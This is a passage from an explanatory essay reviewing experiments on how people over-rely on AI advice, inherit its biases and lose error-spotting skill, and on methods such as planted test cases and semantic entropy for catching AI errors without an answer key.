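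In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They still adopted 58% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 80% among people without payment or feedback. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers, 92% instead of 88%. Payment and feedback therefore made people better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more sceptical.

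The experiment always combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which helped. The distinction matters for questions that users cannot check, because an employer could still pay people to be careful, but feedback requires someone who knows the right answer.

Shaw and Nave call the tendency to adopt AI output with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from the ordinary use of a tool such as a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps reasoning about the rest. The experiments measured people's answers but not how much thought went into them, so a person who considered the puzzle, was unsure, and decided that the assistant was more likely to be right would look the same as one who did not think at all. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that performs better can be sensible.

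### Fewer people answer "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI changes people's willingness to decline a question when they can't find the answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly.

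In Study 1b, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined only 3%. In Study 2, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 0–100 scale, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Since people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been right.

The last three studies also tested the effect of payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and gained and lost nothing if they declined to answer. Study 3 reminded people of these rules at every question. Study 4 did the same but displayed the AI's answer automatically, as many search engines do.

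| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3: declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4: declined to answer | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Study 2: answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3: answered correctly | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4: answered correctly | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

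Under these payment rules, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 3, people with AI got 16% of the questions right and about 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question.

Payment helped in part. Paid participants asked for advice less often in Studies 2 and 3, and those with AI gave more correct answers in all three studies. The advice was the same with and without payment, so at least some unpaid participants could probably have done better by not following it. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, and doing so may explain some of the improvement.

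The lower share of "I don't know" answers is not in itself a mistake. If the AI had been right 76% of the time, answering nearly every question with a confidence of 76 would have been appropriate. Participants had no obvious way to know that these questions were unusually hard for the model. Several stronger models often answered most of them correctly, though all failed on the hardest. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when AI advice is usually right.

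### Physicians with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

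Physicians who received recommendations without these errors averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, about 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

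Errors still got through in the trial even though every participant had taken a course on AI. Because every participant had taken it, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced errors. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians who received faulty advice in half their cases did better or worse than physicians working alone would have. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial, with 72 physicians, that tested a way to reduce such errors.

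### When deferring is sensible

A natural objection to all these experiments is that they use far more errors than people normally encounter. Shaw and Nave made GPT-4o give wrong answers to their puzzles half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model could hardly ever answer. If a system is usually right, accepting its answers may be the best policy, even though some will be wrong.

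Shaw and Nave's figures support much of this objection. In their first experiment, access to a correct assistant added 25.2 right answers per 100 puzzles, and access to a wrong one removed 14.3. If these effects stay the same, an assistant's overall effect is easy to calculate from its accuracy.

| The assistant is right | Right answers gained per 100 puzzles | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
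| 50% of the time | 12.6 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| 80% of the time | 20.2 | 2.9 | 17.3 |
| 95% of the time | 23.9 | 0.7 | 23.2 |

The assistant would help overall if it was right more than about 36% of the time. In the experiment it was wrong half the time, and people who had it still did slightly better than people who didn't. If it were right 95% of the time, people using it would get about 69% of the puzzles right. If their confidence stayed at 77%, it would exceed their accuracy by 8 points, compared with about 20 points for people without an assistant.

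The physicians' results also depend on how often the recommendations are faulty. Faulty recommendations in half the cases lowered the average score by 14 points, or about 28 points per faulty case if the other cases were unaffected. At that rate, one faulty recommendation in 20 would lower the average by about 1.4 points.

People can also do worse by relying on AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some of the physicians with access might have done better by following the model more.

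The objection is therefore right about averages. These experiments, like the video experiment by Møller and colleagues, estimate what happens when an error occurs, but not how often people encounter one.

Even that estimate could be too high or too low for real errors. It could be too high because researchers can plant mistakes that are more tempting than most, such as a wrong answer to a puzzle that people already find plausible. But simple arithmetic exposes that answer, while the designer has no comparable test for a wrong statement about contract law, so real errors could also be harder to catch. Training may have widened this gap by removing many of the errors that people find easiest to spot.

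High average accuracy also doesn't justify deferring to an assistant on every subject. Someone who knows that an assistant is less accurate on contract law than it is overall should still check its legal answers.

### Losing the skill to notice errors

People who defer to AI may also lose skill if they stop practising, and they rely partly on that skill to notice errors. This harm would not be visible in any single decision.

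*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of their ratings were correct, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were correct only 46% of the time, compared with 20% for inexperienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the exact rates may not apply to a real system.

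If relying on AI reduces users' skill, their trust could rise without any improvement in the system. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a user notices five of the ten errors in every 100 answers. To that user, the system appears 95% accurate. If the user's skill declines until they notice only two of the ten, the system appears 98% accurate, although they now miss eight errors instead of five. The user then has more reason to trust the system and less reason to check its answers, so they get even less practice.

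A more accurate system can make up for some of this loss. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while the share of errors the user notices falls from 50% to 20%, the user misses four errors per 100 outputs instead of five. A user who still noticed half the errors would miss only two or three.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people lost skill over four weeks. The 67 participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, they first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

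The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But on new items that people judged alone afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this fall was on fake items. Accuracy on real items did not rise, so people had not simply become more likely to call everything real.

People's accuracy before using the chatbot in each session is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the result is compatible with either no loss of skill or a substantial one. The study shows more clearly that people did worse just after using the chatbot. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain this.

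The study also had no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without AI. Such a group might have become less accurate too, for example because people lost interest, so the claim that the chatbot weakened people's skills is plausible but unproven.

Participants who used a chatbot to judge news did not get better at judging it alone, even though the chatbot explained its reasoning about each item. About a quarter said that they were getting better at detecting fake news while performance was falling, according to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. People who misjudge their own skill in this way may also overestimate their chance of noticing when an AI is wrong.

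How the chatbot conducted the conversation may have affected how well people detected fake items afterwards. Asking guiding questions was correlated with better detection, but the researchers examined many strategies, and this correlation was weak enough to have arisen by chance.

The researchers in this study had removed the items that the chatbot misclassified in testing, so following its advice was almost always right. Relying on it could hurt people's performance later, when they faced new items without it. Shaw and Nave cite a similar concern from medicine, where physicians who had used AI during endoscopy performed worse without it.

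People who use an AI system still need to be able to notice errors, because the system is occasionally wrong. Losing that ability therefore matters more than losing a skill that is no longer needed, such as fast long division. An organisation that relies on its staff to catch an AI's mistakes has a reason to let them keep practising on cases without AI, even if those cases take longer.

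## Whether trust guards against bias and unintended consequences

Suppose the freelance designer asks her assistant what to charge the new client, and it suggests $70 an hour. A man with the same experience asks the same question and gets $80. Designers charge both rates, so neither answer looks wrong, and neither person sees the other's. If the assistant regularly suggests lower rates to women, it is biased, but she could not tell from her own conversation.

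*Bias* here means systematic error, a tendency to be wrong in the same direction about the same kind of case. It can amount to discrimination when the cases are people from a particular group. A factual error is often easier to catch because someone can find it by checking a single output, for example by looking up a court case and finding that it does not exist. Each decision in a biased series may be defensible on its own, so that the bias is visible only when many decisions are compared.

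### How many cases it takes to see a bias

Suppose a system approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 50% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. The number of applicants per group that an observer needs in order to detect the gap is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits the risk of seeing a gap where there is none. The 0.84 gives the observer 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With rates of 60% and 50%, the answer is about 385 applicants per group, more than most users ever see.

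Smaller gaps take far more applicants to detect. Detecting a gap between approval rates of 55% and 50% takes about 1,560 applicants per group. More applicants are also needed when one group is small. If only one applicant in ten belongs to the group with the 50% approval rate, the observer needs about 2,170 applicants in total to detect the original gap, instead of 770.

An applicant sees only one decision, and even a loan officer who sees 20 applicants from each group could miss the difference. On average, the system would approve 12 from the first group and 10 from the second, but by chance the second group would do at least as well as the first about a third of the time.

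Even 385 cases per group show only that approval rates differ. Whether the difference is unfair depends on whether the applicants were equally likely to repay, and the lender can't observe repayment by applicants it refused, a problem known as selective labels.

A good estimate of a system's overall accuracy does little to guard against bias. If a system is 95% accurate for nine tenths of its users and 75% accurate for the rest, it is 93% accurate overall. Someone who trusts it to be right 93% of the time has calibrated trust on average, but trusts its outputs for the smaller group far too much.

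### A risk score that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found racial bias in software that US health systems widely used to choose patients for extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a proxy label for illness, but the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care.

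Such a model can pass an ordinary evaluation. Suppose doctors could score illness from 0 to 10, and a health system spends $1,000 per point on patients in group A but only $700 per point on patients in group B. A model predicts these costs perfectly, and the health system offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000. Patients in group A qualify with a score of 7, but patients in group B need a 10. An evaluator who compares predicted with actual costs will find no errors in either group.

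Reviewing patients one at a time would reveal little about the bias. A nurse might see a patient from group B with an illness score of 8 and a predicted cost of $5,600. The prediction is correct, and many other patients also fall below the threshold. To find the bias, someone has to compare how ill patients in different groups are at the same risk score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that the algorithm's bias reduced the number of Black patients chosen for extra care by more than half, and that correcting it would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

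### What trust can do

Trust is useful when it closely follows a system's performance, because it leads people to use the system for the tasks it does well and look elsewhere for the others.

Trust also keeps people from rejecting good advice, and good advice can improve their own judgement. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. While they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they had learned from it rather than copied it.

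The benefits of trust don't protect people from a bias they cannot see. Trust can help them use an AI system for the right tasks only if they know where it fails. Trust can also make them willing to learn from the system, but that willingness exposes them to any bias it has.

### Reputation when buyers cannot judge quality

Another argument for trust is that it gives companies that depend on it a reason to find and correct bias in their products before customers discover it and possibly leave.

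This works only if customers can find out. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a *search good*, which buyers inspect before paying, and wine as an *experience good*, whose quality they learn by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added *credence goods*, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. With car repairs, for example, a mechanic may replace a part and the car may run well, but the owner still does not know whether the old part would have lasted. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that the customer's worry therefore continues after the repair and the bill.

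The output of an AI system can be an experience good or a credence good. A recipe is an experience good, because the cook tastes the result. Legal advice is often a credence good, because the dispute that would test it may never arise. The fairness of a hiring tool is also a credence quality for the employer, who may see everyone it recommends do well but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

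A supplier interested only in profit will correct a fault if

*k* < *q* × *V*,

where *k* is the cost of correcting it, *q* is the chance that customers would otherwise discover it, and *V* is the business the supplier would then lose. Suppose a correction costs $2 million and discovery would cost $50 million. The supplier will correct the fault if the chance of discovery is above 4%. A chatbot that crashes every hour easily meets this condition. A hiring tool that ranks one group slightly too low may not. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected loss is only $500,000, and leaving the bias in place is cheaper.

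Concern for reputation can lead suppliers to spend money fixing the faults that customers notice, such as slow or clumsy answers, and to neglect the others.

The comparison with car repair is imperfect because research on credence goods is largely about fraud, where a mechanic knows that a repair is unnecessary. The supplier of a biased AI system may not know about the bias and has little incentive to look for it. But AI suppliers are also more exposed than mechanics, because a single product may serve millions of people and one outside study can damage the supplier's reputation with all its customers at once. Independent audits make reputation more effective by raising *q*. Without audits, customers' trust gives a supplier little reason to correct a bias that customers cannot detect.

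### Biased advice in hiring

Many employers rely on their own staff to catch bias that the suppliers of AI hiring tools missed. In one survey, 80% of organisations using these tools said they do not reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well such review works. They had 528 people in the United States choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, and analysed 1,526 of these choices. Each time, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the researchers had made these four about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and helped to disguise the study's purpose.

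Participants first chose candidates without AI, and then with neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased recommendations from a simulated AI. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied or reversed the preferences they had measured in three real language models. Since participants had to choose three of four qualified people, they usually picked two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often White candidates were the majority of those picked for high-status jobs.

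| AI recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's recommendations were neutral or moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from them. When the bias was extreme, participants resisted slightly but still followed the recommendations about 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs.

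The four candidates in this experiment were about equally good, so it was reasonable to let the AI break the tie, and no participant saw enough recommendations to notice a moderate bias. Real applicants are rarely so evenly matched, and recruiters with a reason to prefer someone might follow the AI less. The participants were also online volunteers whose choices affected nobody. The experiment best shows what happens when a reviewer has no strong view, which is also when an employer might hope AI advice would do the least harm.

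Having a low opinion of the recommendations did little to protect people from the AI's bias. For high-status jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White candidates than when there was no AI. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, extreme bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. These comparisons are exploratory, and participants rated the recommendations after making their choices.

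Human review can also make a biased decision harder to challenge. An applicant might question a rejection that came from a computer, but a recruiter's signature makes it look like a considered judgement. If the recruiter almost always agrees with the AI, the signature adds little evidence that the decision was right. Human review may also remove a legal protection, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing.

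People who lose out from an AI decision may not complain about it either. *For Me or Against Me?* reports several studies in which people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and accepted it more readily, when it came from AI than from a person. This kind of trust can deprive an organisation of complaints that might have revealed a bias.

### Bias that people learn from AI

Biased advice can continue to affect people after they stop receiving it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose a fictional disease from pictures of tissue, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictional AI labelled each picture as positive or negative. It mislabelled every picture with 40% dark and 60% light cells and labelled all the others correctly.

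People could see these errors by looking at the picture. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten critical pictures, compared with 0.69 for those without it. Two further experiments, with about 200 people each, tested what happened when the AI was present for only part of the task. The table shows the share of critical pictures that people got wrong.

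| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after they stopped using it. They also tended to follow the AI's bias when classifying new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Doing the task well on their own first did not protect people from the bias when they later received the AI's help.

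In the second experiment, 58% of participants who had the AI's help said they had noticed its errors, as did 81% of all participants in the third. People who trusted medical AI more also made more of the same errors as the AI in the first two experiments (correlations of 0.47 and 0.49), but not in the third (0.08). Participants rated their trust at the end, so following the AI may have raised their trust, rather than trust leading them to follow it.

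Vicente and Matute suggest that people either learned a new rule from the AI or needed time to start paying attention again. The second phase came straight after the first, so the experiments do not show whether the mistake would last for weeks. The participants were also not doctors, who can compare an AI's labels with other knowledge.

Glickman and Sharot found that AI can amplify a bias it learns from people and pass it on. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers classified sets as "more sad" 65% of the time.

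The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If 53 of 100 labels are "more sad" and nothing in the pictures helps predict which ones, the best a model can do is always answer "more sad", which matches 53 labels. When the researchers trained the model on random labels with this slight imbalance, it always answered "more sad". When they used accurate labels and switched 3% of them, the bias stayed at 3%.

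Another 50 people then judged new sets of faces. After giving a first answer, they saw the model's answer each time and could change their own. Their first answers became more biased, with "more sad" rising from 50.7% of answers in the first block of trials with the AI to 61.4% in the last. Bias did not increase in this way among people who saw other people's answers instead of the model's.

The researchers misinformed two more groups about where the answers came from, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the label "AI". The table shows how often people changed their answer when the other answer differed from theirs.

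| | Labelled as AI | Labelled as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Answers from people | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The label alone roughly doubled or tripled the changes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with stated trust, because the researchers controlled what people believed about the source. Both misinformed groups also became more biased over time, but less so than people who knew they were working with AI.

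In the experiment with moving dots, people worked with both a biased algorithm and an accurate one. The biased one overestimated the movement to the right by about 25 points, and people's own overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, which is a small effect. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although by the researchers' measures both had influenced them equally.

Brief exposure to images from a real product also shifted people's choices. When Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. People chose which of six photographed people was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing some of these pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. It did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.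 As with the diagnosis task, nobody measured how long the effect lasted.

A bias in one widely used system can do more harm than equally large biases in many individuals. If half of a company's recruiters favour one group by 10 points and half favour the other by 10 points, the company as a whole treats the two groups equally. If they all start following a tool that favours the first group by 5 points, each recruiter is less biased than before, but the company now favours that group by 5 points.

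### Whether distrust does better

If trust lets bias through, it might seem safer to have suspicious reviewers. Suppose they override a random share *v* of an AI's decisions and decide those cases themselves. The gap in approval rates between two groups is then

(1 − *v*) × *G*(AI) + *v* × *G*(human),

where *G*(AI) and *G*(human) are the gaps that the AI and the reviewers would each produce alone. If the AI's gap is 20 points and unbiased reviewers override a fifth of its decisions, a gap of 16 points remains. If the reviewers' own gap is 30 points in the same direction, overriding increases the total to 22. Distrust reduces bias only if reviewers are less biased than the AI, and it does so slowly unless they override a large share of decisions.

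However, reviewers do not override a system's decisions at random. Suppose a fair system approves 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, and a reviewer approves ten more from the first group after reading their files sympathetically. The reviewer has changed only 5% of the 200 decisions, perhaps with a good reason each time, but the approval rates are now 60% and 50%.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both risks in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were 528 people who had earlier done sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each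 professional's pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

Some professionals decided alone. Others saw recommendations from either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told them which AI they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

This information did not make people any more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Their behaviour looked more like algorithm aversion than blind trust. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, though that gain may be overstated because the AI models had learned from the same applicants.

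People can reject much of an AI's advice and still take on its bias. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men. This gap disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a bias against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italians.

The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, whichever AI they had. German and Italian professionals, for example, tended to prefer applicants from their own country. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit these preferences. But the preferences had about as much influence on people who had no AI, so the experiment does not suggest that AI advice strengthened that influence. The fair AI reduced gender bias, so relying on it more could have made decisions fairer.

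In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. This further limits their oversight. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and said that without feedback they could not judge how well they or the AI had done.

A specific warning may work better than general suspicion. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their diagnosis task with 175 students. While using the AI, students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the critical pictures, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read neither. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically reliable, and only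 in the second half of the trials with AI.

The students without a warning estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, when it was actually 17%. Their estimate was the most accurate of the three groups, but they followed the AI's errors most often. Knowing roughly how often it was wrong did not help them notice that it was always wrong about the same kind of picture. In another experiment in the study, a general warning reduced errors, but people with AI still made more errors than people without it.

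Wilson and colleagues studied a different kind of preparation, a test of unconscious associations between race and status. People who took it before choosing candidates seemed to favour stereotypes about 13% less, but no direct comparison between groups was significant. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of hiring decisions by people, by AI and by the two together.

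### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have nevertheless made human reviewers a main safeguard. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand it and respond when something goes wrong.

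The requirement does not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in the summer of 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. They were delayed partly to give companies access to technical standards first.

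Vicente and Matute, citing Green (2022) and others, write that current policy relies heavily on effective collaboration between people and AI as a safeguard. They add that legislation does not specify what adequate supervision is or what skills overseers need. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's report on its experiment, rejects the assumption that human oversight will automatically counteract AI bias. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written by the researchers who ran the hiring experiment, also argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short.

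Oversight can work when the error is visible. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers, cites people who took control of self-driving cars getting into danger and child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But in an experiment by the same researchers, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked.

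Unlike a driver, who can see danger on the road ahead, a recruiter who reviews one biased recommendation may see nothing unusual. At 30 applicants a week, divided equally between two groups, a recruiter would need about six months to see the 770 cases required to detect a gap between approval rates of 60% and 50%. They would also have to keep a tally by group, and no single case would give them a reason to start one. A company with 20 such recruiters could detect the gap in less than two weeks if it combined their records.

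## What can stand in for a missing answer

A company can find a bias by combining its recruiters' records, even without knowing who deserved any particular job. Other methods can also partly replace an answer key, but each catches only some errors, and several require knowing the right answer in at least some cases.

### Planted cases

An organisation can mix questions whose answers it knows into a system's ordinary work. For example, a law firm might ask an assistant 300 questions about contract clauses that courts have already ruled on, and count the wrong answers.

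If the assistant's error rate on such questions is *p* and its errors are independent of each other, it will answer all *n* questions correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose it makes no errors. The highest error rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

This is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 correct answers, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct answers in a row. A single error among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

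The limit applies only to questions like the planted ones. If 270 of the 300 questions concerned consumer contracts and 30 concerned clauses that forbid working for competitors, the limit for the second type is about 10%. The freelance designer, whose question is of the second type, would learn little from the overall figure of 1%. The test can also be too easy if the court rulings were in the model's training text, because the model may reproduce a published ruling and still fail on a new clause. When the supplier replaces the model, the firm has to repeat the test.

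Planted cases can expose omissions, which are hard to find by reading a draft. If the firm already knows which precedent decides a question, it can see at once whether the assistant left that precedent out.

The same method can measure how well people catch errors. Suppose the import firm adds 50 forms with deliberate errors to an employee's pile and removes them before anything goes to customs. The employee catches 40 of them, or 80%, and also finds 16 real errors. If the employee catches real errors at the same rate, the firm can estimate that the pile contained 16/0.8 = 20 of them and that the employee missed four. But if real errors are harder to spot and the employee catches only half, the pile contained 32 and the employee missed 16. Training may have removed many of a system's obvious errors, so deliberate errors that are easy to invent may be easier to catch than the real ones that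 remain.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Without an answer key, a user can ask a system the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change for no good reason. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

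Their method samples about ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form, it is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If all ten answers mean the same, *H* is 0. If they split five to five, it is 1, and if they split seven, two and one, it is about 1.16. A high value is a warning that the answer may be arbitrary. For a longer text, the method splits the text into separate factual claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer those questions again.

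Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. A similar measure that ignored meaning reached 0.69. The models were small by today's standards. Sampling ten answers takes much more computation than sampling one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a less demanding successor, semantic entropy probes, which estimate the same quantity from a model's internal activity.

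Semantic entropy cannot find an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated errors that varied from errors that stayed the same. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. AUC can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary, which can make a repeated error look more certain than a right answer.

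In the same study, larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many repeated ones. Agreement checks could therefore become less useful as models improve. If a model makes 60 errors that vary and 40 that it repeats, the check can catch at most 60% of them. If a better model makes 20 that vary but still repeats 40, the check can catch at most a third.

Very high agreement can be particularly misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The questions were multiple choice, and part of the agreement came from the model favouring certain positions in the list of options. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the 48% doesn't indicate current error rates. Agreement also failed in *The Alignment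 Paradox* (2026), which looked only at answers that two small models gave a probability of at least 95%. Repeated sampling separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.52 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing. A measure of how much probability the model's final layer still spread over other words did somewhat better, at 0.73 and 0.69.

### Agreement among different models

A second model might not repeat the first one's mistake. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share rises to

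*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge true and false claims and found a correlation of about 0.25 in which false claims they accepted. The table shows what a correlation of this size would mean for two models that each answer 10,000 yes/no questions with 90% accuracy.

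| | Both right | Models disagree | Both wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 8,100 | 1,800 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 8,325 | 1,350 | 325 | 3.8% |

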